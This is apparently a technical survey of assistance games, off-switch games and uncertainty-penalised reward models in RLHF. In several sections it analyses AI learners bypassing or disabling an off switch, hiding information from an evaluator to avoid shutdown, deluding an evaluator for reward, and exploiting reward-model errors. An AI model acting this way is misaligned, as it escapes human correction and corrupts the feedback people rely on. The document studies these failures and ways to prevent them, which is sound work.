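To weaken the learner's incentive to influence the designer, an *assistance game* changes what the learner maximizes. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a game between a human and a robot who share one payoff, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. The payoff depends on the state $s$, the human's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$, and $\theta$, which describes what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$, but both know its prior distribution.

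The robot aims to make things go well by the human's own measure, even if it never learns that measure for certain. It uses the human's scores only as evidence about $\theta$.

The shared payoff also changes how the human should behave. In one example, a robot watches while a human chooses to make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then chooses to make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

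If $\theta$ is 0.48, staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, and the robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, their own work is worth 0.04 less, but a robot that expects the human to teach it will infer that the human hardly cares which it makes, and will make 50 of each, worth 50. Under the best joint plan, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

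Such plans require a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two-player problem reduces to a single-player one, in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$, but even this is hard to solve. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the first scalable method was AssistanceZero, which gave effective help in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

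### The value of an off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a very small assistance game to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is $U$, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational human allows the action when $U$ is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. The robot therefore compares

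$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]}_{\text{wait}} \quad\text{with}\quad \underbrace{\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)}_{\text{act or stop at once}}$$

Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and at least 0, so waiting is never worse. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of $U$.

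For example, suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and stopping is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is 4 more than acting at once, which is the average loss that the human prevents.

A robot that treated $U$ as exactly 2 would see no benefit in waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that replacing an uncertain reward with its average is safe only when the robot cannot learn more about the reward. This robot can learn more by waiting, because the human's decision depends on $U$. If lightning switched the robot off instead of the human, and was as likely to do so before a good action as before a bad one, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

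### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever $U$ is. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6\times 10(1-\varepsilon) - 0.4\times 10\,\varepsilon = 6-10\varepsilon$$

If the human makes one mistake in ten decisions, the gain from waiting falls from 4 to 3, and at four in ten it disappears. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it thinks the action has a 0.9 probability of being good, acting at once is worth 8 and waiting is worth $9-10\varepsilon$, so it waits only if the human's error rate $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

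*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that the choice depends on how confident the robot is in itself and in the human. For instance, when stock trades take milliseconds, a person cannot process the data in time to decide well.

People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the human allow the action with probability $\pi(U)=1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a higher $\beta$ means a less reliable human. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting is

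$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

$\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and $\pi'(U)$ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to $U$. The first term is the benefit of the human knowing something about $U$, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about its task, and the toddler is very unreliable, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

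Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a version in which the robot first receives a noisy signal of the human's preferences. The human gained most when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the human lost more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information in this game. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

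### The prior comes back

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make a robot act without asking. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book Alice a hotel. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$, asking is worth $40.5-41\varepsilon$, so the robot does better to book without asking once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Alice might lie or deceive herself, or the robot might mishear her.

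Such a robot is still willing to hear Alice's answer. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 per cent and Alice says no, the robot thinks there is about a 16 per cent chance that she really wants the hotel. Since she would gain far more from a good booking than lose from a bad one, the booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, and the robot makes it. Neth concludes that wanting to learn from people is different from deferring to them.

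Whether the robot seeks information depends on how it makes decisions. The off-switch result resembles a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem assumes a decision-maker who maximizes expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse free information because it could be misleading, so the theorem doesn't cover cautious planners like the one that kept the robot out of the lava. Exact Bayesian updating also takes too much computation in general, and Neth argues that any chance of updating wrongly can make it rational to refuse information in some situations.

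If people sometimes give misleading signals, whether the robot in an assistance game defers depends on its prior. Neth suspects that the correct prior is as hard to write down as the correct reward, which the assistance game was meant to spare designers from specifying. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has a related weakness. It proves that when the human is partly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But its worked example assumes that both sides know the prior, an assumption the paper calls unlikely to hold in practice.

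In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic about the cases that matter most. A person who urgently asks an AI system to stop gives it evidence that continuing could be disastrous. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects the system to continue anyway has to explain why it would badly misunderstand human preferences, or care little about them, even when people state them emphatically.

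A request to stop can persuade a robot that was fairly confident its plan was safe, but may not persuade one that was far too confident. Suppose a plan is worth 10 unless it causes a catastrophe worth −10,000, to which the robot gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. The plan is then worth about 9 on average. Suppose also that the probability of people asking the robot to stop is 0.9 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.01 if not. After a request, the probability of catastrophe rises to about 0.9 per cent and the plan is worth about −79, so the robot stops. If the robot had started with a probability of 1 in 100 million, the plan would still be worth almost exactly 10 after the same request, and the robot would carry on.

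### When each side knows something the other does not

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side information the other lacks. In one example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

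| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human must decide based only on the version. They refuse on 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the human is perfectly rational and the assistant shares their goals exactly.

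If the assistant could say which type of code it had, the human could make every decision and get an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, when either side can pass on everything it has seen, the other can safely make all the decisions. Partial improvements are less predictable, and in some cases giving the human more information, or the assistant a slightly richer set of messages, makes the assistant ask less often under the best joint plan. A human who does not account for the assistant's behaviour may do worse with more information, which gives a well-meaning assistant a reason to keep them less informed.

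### Rewards as samples from the evaluator's beliefs

Assistance games leave open how the learner should interpret a reward from someone who may be wrong about what has happened. Michael Cohen proposes an answer in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*. The learner assumes that the evaluator has a prior over the possible starting states of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule as the two of them watch the same actions and observations. To set a reward, the evaluator draws one possible state from this posterior and reports its utility. If we simplify by giving each state its own utility, then

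$$r_t = u(\hat s_t), \qquad \hat s_t \sim p_E(s\mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the record so far, $p_E$ is the evaluator's posterior and $u$ is the evaluator's utility function. The learner doesn't know the true state, the evaluator's prior or $u$, and keeps probabilities for all three. It then chooses the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_L\Big[\sum_t u(s_t)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_L$ averages over the learner's own beliefs and $s_t$ is the true state. The reward doesn't appear in this objective at all. It only helps the learner find out what $u$ is. (Inverse reward design is similar, but there the learner assumes it knows which environment the designer had in mind.)

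For example, suppose the learner can move to any state numbered 0 to 10, and everyone can see which state it is in. The utility of each state is either its number or minus its number. The sign is the same for every state, and both signs are equally likely. A learner that ignored its rewards could expect 0 from any plan. But a learner that uses them can go to state 5 first. If the reward there is 5, it goes on to state 10, for a total utility of 15. If the reward is −5, it goes back to state 0, for a total of −5. The average is 5, so honest rewards help the learner even though it doesn't try to maximize them.

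### The delusion that the learner turns down

Cohen gives an example in which the evaluator holds a false belief that the learner could gain from exploiting. State C is worth 10 at every step, and state B is worth −1. A third state, BC, looks exactly like C but is as bad as B. The starting state, A, and a retreat state, D, are worth 0. The learner is almost certain of all this.

From A, the learner can try to reach C. Suppose the attempt leads to C half the time and to B half the time, and that the learner can then stay or retreat to D. It can also first take an action called "delude", after which the attempt always ends in BC.

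The evaluator sees the learner take this action but probably doesn't understand what it does. It gives a probability of 8/9 to having started in a different state, which looks like A but where "delude" has no effect. When it then sees what looks like C, its probability that this really is C is

$$\frac{\tfrac89\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac89\times\tfrac12+\tfrac19\times 1} = \frac45$$

It will give a reward of 10 four times in five and −1 otherwise, for an average of 7.8. The table compares the two policies after the learner has converged.

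| Policy | Average reward per step | Average true utility per step |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt, stay if the result is C, otherwise retreat | 5 | 5 |
| Delude, attempt, stay | 7.8 | −1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning would push a learner toward deluding the evaluator, because that would maximize reward. Cohen's learner makes the honest attempt, because its objective depends on the true state and its model correctly rates BC as bad. This case resembles the assistant that hid its error messages, but here the evaluator sees every action and is wrong only about the actions' effects.

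Cohen conjectures that the learner never tries to deceive the evaluator, and gives an informal argument for this rather than a proof. When the observations reveal more about the true state, the rewards reveal more about $u$, so the learner has an interest in keeping the evaluator well informed. One objection in the discussion of the proposal was that nobody had defined deception precisely. Cohen replied that the learner's design doesn't use the concept, so a bad definition could undermine the argument about the learner but couldn't change the learner's behavior.

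The argument is weakest when the learner already knows $u$. The learner then has nothing more to learn from the rewards and no reason to care what the evaluator believes. It gains nothing from deception itself, but it would deceive the evaluator if it estimated that doing so would lead to a better state. For example, if the evaluator could also switch the learner off, and the learner was sure that this would be a mistake, it might hide whatever would prompt the evaluator to do it.

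The learner also has to separate the evaluator's beliefs from its goals. Suppose the evaluator always gives BC a reward of 10. It may be certain that it is looking at C, or it may know that it is looking at BC and like BC just as much. The learner should act in opposite ways in these two cases, but both predict the same reward, so it has to rely on its prior or find other evidence. Assuming that the evaluator samples a state from its beliefs makes this slightly easier, because an occasional reward of −1 would show that the evaluator had doubts. A person would be more likely to give a single score of 7.8, and Cohen acknowledges that people won't produce rewards by sampling from their beliefs.

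The construction also covers every world that a computer could in principle simulate, so nobody could run it as written. It describes what an ideal learner would do with its rewards, but not how to train one.

### The evaluator's own reason to mislead

If the learner treats rewards as signs of the evaluator's beliefs and goals, the evaluator may gain by misstating its goals. The learner acts on its own beliefs about the world, so an evaluator with different beliefs will sometimes think the learner's choice is wrong. The evaluator could then adjust the rewards to change that choice.

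Suppose a working pump is worth 10, whichever design it uses. The evaluator gives design X a 0.7 probability of working and design Y a 0.6 probability, while the learner gives X 0.4 and Y 0.8. If the evaluator reports its values honestly, the learner expects 4 from X and 8 from Y, so it builds Y. But the evaluator expects 7 from X and only 6 from Y. If the evaluator instead claims that a working X is worth 25, the learner expects 10 from X and builds it.

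The rewards therefore have to give both sides a reason to be honest. Let $\pi_u$ be the policy the learner follows when the evaluator reports the desirability function $u$, and let $p(m)$ be the evaluator's probabilities for world models. Honesty is the evaluator's best choice if

$$\sum_m p(m)\,U_{m,u}(\pi_u)\;\ge\;\sum_m p(m)\,U_{m,u}(\pi_{u'})\quad\text{for every false report } u'$$

In the example, the left-hand side is 6 and the right-hand side can be 7. A learner that expected such exaggeration would discount every report and then misunderstand an honest evaluator.

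Cohen accepts the objection but doesn't consider it a big problem. He thinks a human evaluator would be wise to report utility honestly instead of assuming that they know something the AI doesn't. The example supports this if the learner is likely to be better informed. The false report gains the evaluator 1 if its own probabilities are right but loses it 4 if the learner's are, because under the learner's probabilities Y has an expected utility of 8 and X only 4. Lying is therefore worthwhile only if the evaluator thinks there is less than a 20 per cent chance that the learner's probabilities are right. An evaluator may have good reason to trust the learner that little, for example early in training.

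Cohen also doubts that every assistance game has a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. In the 2016 version, the two sides share a payoff and a prior, so neither can gain by departing alone from the best joint plan. If their priors differ, they may disagree about which joint plan is best, so this argument no longer works.

### What two-sided oversight requires

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies a game in which only the human knows the goal and only the machine knows the state of the world. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot can sense whether the shelf is sound, but the human operator cannot see this. Only the operator knows how much they value speed and safety.

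An action's average value to the operator in the example is the sum of the values they give its possible outcomes, weighted by probabilities that only the robot knows. The quick grasp is worth 430 to them if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, because the load will then probably topple. The robot can go ahead or ask first, which lowers the value by 100. If asked, the operator can trust the robot or stop it at no further loss. The robot and the operator both know that 30 per cent of shelves are damaged. The robot also thinks there is only an even chance that the operator is the kind who would want to stop the grasp, since another kind would accept it even on a damaged shelf.

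Now suppose the shelf is damaged. An operator who treats the question as routine values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and lets it proceed. The robot foresees this, so it doesn't give up 100 to ask. The load topples, even though the robot knows about the danger and the operator would want to stop the grasp, which would lose nothing.

The accident doesn't happen if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when a shelf is damaged. The operator can then infer the damage from the question alone. On a damaged shelf, asking is worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 to the robot. On a sound one, the robot would lose 100 by asking and might stop a useful grasp, so it has no reason to ask.

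Tong proves where the line falls in each case. With $b$ for the probability that the operator would want to stop a dangerous grasp, and $q$ for the share of damaged shelves, a team that understands the signal should ask about a damaged shelf whenever

$$b > \frac{100}{840} \approx 0.12$$

This condition doesn't depend on $q$, because the question reveals the damage. If the operator ignores what the question reveals, the robot asks only if $q$ is also above 430/1270, or about 0.34. In the example, $q$ is 30 per cent, so the robot doesn't ask. Whenever the first condition holds but $q$ is too low, the robot knows that an action is harmful and nobody stops it.

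Repeated rounds can correct the operator's beliefs. In the warehouse, a damaged shelf causes an accident 90 per cent of the time and a sound one never does, so the operator usually learns the truth from the first accident. Tong shows that the average number of rounds needed is roughly the required change in the operator's log-odds divided by the information in each outcome. The robot can also keep asking until the operator understands why it is asking. If the operator responds only from the next round on, always asking about damaged shelves is still better than never asking when $b$ exceeds $0.12/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is each round's weight relative to the previous one. Neither method prevents the first dangerous grasp.

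The exact thresholds cover a simple case with two kinds of shelf, two kinds of operator, and independent beliefs about the shelf and the operator. Tong leaves open the best policy over many rounds and what happens when the robot's actions permanently change the world. The robot and the operator also share a payoff and a prior, so the operator has no reason to exaggerate. But an operator who distrusted the robot's sensors might claim to care more about safety than they do.

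## Lowering the reward where reward models disagree

An assistance game needs a learner that treats rewards as evidence. AI companies mostly train language models to maximize a score instead, so a reward-setter that is unsure of its scores has to adjust them to reflect that uncertainty. One way is to train several reward models on the same human judgements and lower the reward wherever they disagree.

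### Why a single score invites exploitation

In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(y)\,]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training, and $\beta$ is the price of drifting away from it. The proposal to reward randomness used the same kind of score, and the solution has the same shape:

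$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose one answer is a million times rarer than another under the reference model but scores 10 points higher. At $\beta=1$, the exponential multiplies its frequency relative to the other answer by about 22,000, so it stays rare. At $\beta=0.5$, the factor is about 485 million, so the trained model gives this answer about 485 times as often as the other, even if the high score was a mistake.

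The highest scores are also the most likely to be mistakes. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The answer with the highest score then has an expected error of about 3.2. The learner can exploit this without any private knowledge, just by searching for high scores. An exact posterior average would already account for this effect, but a reward model trained on limited data doesn't compute one.

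The drift penalty limits the damage, but it penalizes moving towards an answer equally whether or not the reward model can score that answer reliably. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that we want the learner to move away from the reference model when the improvement is certain.

### Three rules for combining reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that differ only in the random choices made during training. The spread of their scores stands in for the reward-setter's posterior. If the $K$ members give an answer the scores $R_1,\dots,R_K$, the reward can be the mean

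$$\hat\mu=\frac1K\sum_i R_i$$

or the minimum, $\min_i R_i$, or the mean less a multiple of the variance:

$$\hat\mu-\lambda\hat\sigma^2,\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac1K\sum_i(R_i-\hat\mu)^2$$

With the mean, one member that wildly overrates an answer can still give it a high reward. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. It uses the same idea as the cautious planning that kept the robot out of the lava, and it can be just as overcautious. The variance penalty falls between the mean and the minimum, but it requires choosing $\lambda$.

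All three rules need scores on a common scale. People's comparisons of two answers to a question determine only the difference between their scores, so one member could add 5 to its score for every answer to that question and fit the data equally well. Taking the minimum would then ignore that member, and the variance would count the arbitrary offset as disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

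### One formula behind the three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the three rules from one principle. It replaces the single score with a *distributional reward model*, which gives each answer a probability distribution $p(r)$ over possible rewards. An ensemble approximates such a model by assigning equal probability to each member's score.

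Now imagine an adversary who wants the answer to look bad. The adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ for each unit of departure from $p$. The effective reward is what remains after the adversary has done its worst:

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

To solve this, let $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and consider the distribution $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the definition of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$ and rearranging gives, for every $Q$,

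$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)=-\beta\log C+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$$

The last term is never negative and is zero only when $Q=Q^*$. So the adversary picks $Q^*$, and

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change anything, and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. When $\beta$ approaches zero, changes are almost free. The adversary then puts all the probability on the lowest score, and $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. Between these limits, the formula expands into

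$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of $p$, $\sigma^2$ its variance, and $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided it is. If $p$ is a bell curve, every term after the variance is zero. This leaves $\mu-\sigma^2/2\beta$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

Hahami and colleagues present this value of $\lambda$ as a principled default that needs no tuning. The value depends on using the same $\beta$ to penalize the learner for drifting from the reference model and the adversary for departing from $p$. They acknowledge that the two penalties could have different coefficients and that they use one for simplicity.

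### An example with ten reward models

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a suspect answer at 1 and the other two score it at −1. All ten score a plain answer at 0.3. The suspect answer has the higher mean, 0.6, so training on the mean reward favors it.

At $\beta=1$, the effective reward of the suspect answer is

$$-\log\big(0.8\,e^{-1}+0.2\,e^{1}\big)\approx0.18$$

The plain answer scores 0.3 at every $\beta$ because the reward models agree on it, so the incentive reverses. The adversary has in effect raised the combined weight of the two dissenting models from 20 to 65 per cent. This lowers the other answer's average score to −0.298, and the penalty for departing from $p$ adds 0.474, which brings the total to 0.18.

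| $\beta$ | Effective reward of the suspect answer | Bell-curve form |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 |

The plain answer has the higher effective reward whenever $\beta$ is below about 1.35, and the size of the correction's effect also depends on $\beta$. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, then at $\beta=1$ the correction only lowers the suspect answer's share from 57 to 47 per cent. At $\beta=0.1$, a learner trained on the mean reward would give the suspect answer 20 times as often as the plain one, while a learner trained on the effective reward would give it once for every 88,000 plain answers.

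The bell-curve form works well for large $\beta$ but fails badly for small ones. Below $\beta=0.2$, it gives the suspect answer a reward below −1, the lowest score from any of the ten models, which no distribution over their scores could justify. The exact formula avoids this but depends heavily on whether the ensemble includes a model that objects to the answer. If one model in five would object, an ensemble of five has a 33 per cent chance of containing no objector, and the effective reward is then 1. Hahami and colleagues recommend the bell-curve form for small ensembles, although they estimate that with five members the variance is typically off by about 71 per cent.

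### When uncertainty should raise the reward

Reversing the signs gives an optimistic formula:

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

At $\beta=1$, it gives the suspect answer 0.81, more than the mean. To derive it, Hahami and colleagues shift the rewards so that the highest possible is 0 and treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer succeeds. They average this probability over $p$ and apply Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. Because the exponential curves upwards, a chance of a very good answer counts for more than an equal chance of a bad one.

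If the reward-setter were certain that member $i$ was right, the learner would multiply an answer's reference probability by $e^{R_i/\beta}$. The optimistic formula takes the ordinary average of these multipliers, while the cautious one takes their harmonic mean, which is close to the smallest values.

The optimistic formula makes sense when nothing is searching for the reward models' errors, or when finding an error is useful. For example, *RewardUQ* (2026) cites research that gives bonuses for uncertain answers to make better use of human feedback. If people look at an uncertain answer and correct the eight reward models, the next round of training will benefit. When a learner trains against fixed reward models, nobody corrects the models' errors, so the reward-setter needs the cautious formula.

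### The first experiments with ensembles

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested the three original rules, using a large reward model with 7 billion parameters as the ground truth. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on these labels. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because real annotators often disagree. They then optimized a small language model against the ensemble and scored the results with the large reward model.

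In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With $n$ up to 12,500, the ensembles improved the final true score over a single reward model by about 30 per cent when the labels were correct, and by up to about 75 per cent when a quarter of them were wrong. With wrong labels, the true score eventually fell when the system optimized the mean, but not when it used the minimum or the variance penalty.

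Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced the decline, but stopping it also required a small drift penalty of $\beta=0.01$. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20 per cent during training with a variance penalty of $\lambda=0.1$.

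These settings are far from the default that Hahami and colleagues propose. At $\beta=0.01$, their formula gives $\lambda=50$, which is 500 times the 0.1 in that run. The formula would give 0.1 only if the adversary's penalty for departing from $p$ were weighted 500 times as heavily as the learner's penalty for drifting. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen $\lambda$ may have been compensating for badly calibrated reward models. They report no training experiments of their own, so tying $\lambda$ to $\beta$ in this way remains untested.

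Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of synthetic ones and were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But on two tasks, pairs of reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

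Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles that shared one. In a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, the largest reward models produced these win rates against the original language model:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Ensemble from five pretraining runs | 90% |

Caution itself added little. The plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall, although the more cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on the summarization task.

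*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) supports the penalty more strongly. Its ensemble consists of small add-on modules trained to differ from one another. In a summarization task, optimizing the mean of their scores still led to substantial exploitation, but an uncertainty penalty eliminated it.

### Errors that every model shares

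If all ten reward models give a bad answer a score of 1, its effective reward is 1 for every $\beta$. Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind, where every member of the ensemble rewarded the same flaw. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers became lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the human data. When they trained a model to improve the quality of its summaries, the summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims can contain fewer errors.

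In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good answers, the answer that a single reward model scored highest had an expected error of 3.2. Averaging five models with independent errors would reduce this to about 1.4. But if half the variance of each model's error is common to all of them, five models reduce it only to 2.5, and no number of models would bring it below 2.3. The variance among the models' scores measures only the independent half of the error variance.

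Adding reward models trained on the same judgements gives no new information about what people want, so it doesn't make the bound that Marklund and colleagues proved for fixed rewards any easier to meet. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states the necessary assumption that the expected size of a reward's error is bounded by a function that rises with disagreement. Singha's method discounts rewards when value estimates or annotators disagree, and it reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent. But the experiments used grid worlds and simulated robots, with simulated annotators, so they don't show that the assumption holds for language models. The long lists and summaries are evidence against it.

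### Measuring unfamiliarity instead

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A reward-setter could therefore penalize answers that are far from the training data, even if every reward model gives them a high score.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to compress each answer into a representation that keeps what predicts human preference and discards the rest. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were clear outliers there compared with answers from before reinforcement learning, while normal answers were not. The researchers penalize an answer's distance from the earlier ones, relative to their usual spread, and prove that this amounts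 to a cautious objective within the representation. If the compression discards something people care about, though, a bad answer might not be an outlier.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. They tested this in best-of-n sampling with a 3-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers when the system chose from 512 candidates.

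| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The small network had trained only on GSM8K, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar problems. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. The reward model was harmful on BigBench-Hard, where its accuracy peaked at 17.3 per cent with fewer candidates and then collapsed as more were added. These experiments used the penalty only to select answers, not to train a model. A learner trained with the penalty could adapt to it, for example by making wrong answers look typical.

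Staying close to familiar answers doesn't guarantee reliable scores either. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on AI-generated preferences between answers, using three strengths of penalty for leaving its reference model. They then trained each of the three versions further on the mean score of three reward models. The version with the strongest penalty gave answers closest to the reward models' training data, but the reward models disagreed about those answers most. It also scored highest on the researchers' measure of cumulative exploitation, with 146 against 31 for the version with the weakest penalty. The evidence is weak, because the experiment compared only three settings and the measure counted only the minority of moments when reward had grown more than accuracy. The researchers also never penalized disagreement, so the experiment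 doesn't test the effective reward.

### Giving uncertain scores less weight

A reward-setter can also ignore a doubtful score instead of lowering it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to *group relative policy optimization*, a common training method. The learner writes several answers to one question, and training reinforces each answer according to its *advantage*, which is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

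In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. A good answer earns 8, and a long, repetitive one earns 20 by mistake. The 20 raises the four answers' average score to 9. This gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66, so training makes the good answer less likely.

Pan and colleagues multiply each advantage by a weight

$$w_i=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}}$$

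where $\sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}$ is the reward model's uncertainty about answer $i$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$ is an estimate of how much the answers really differ. A very uncertain answer gets a weight near zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it much. This is gentler on a good answer that the reward model doesn't understand than a large penalty would be. But the formula still subtracts the original group average of 9. The good answer in the example would therefore keep a negative advantage, even though the mistaken score that caused it no longer counts for much.

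Pan and colleagues' results measure only how well the method predicts its own reliability. Each method selected the half of the test answers it was most certain about. On a safety dataset, the new method's mean squared error on its selection was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the best alternative. They leave a broader evaluation of reinforcement learning to future work, so these results don't show that the weights reduce reward hacking.

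### Calibration

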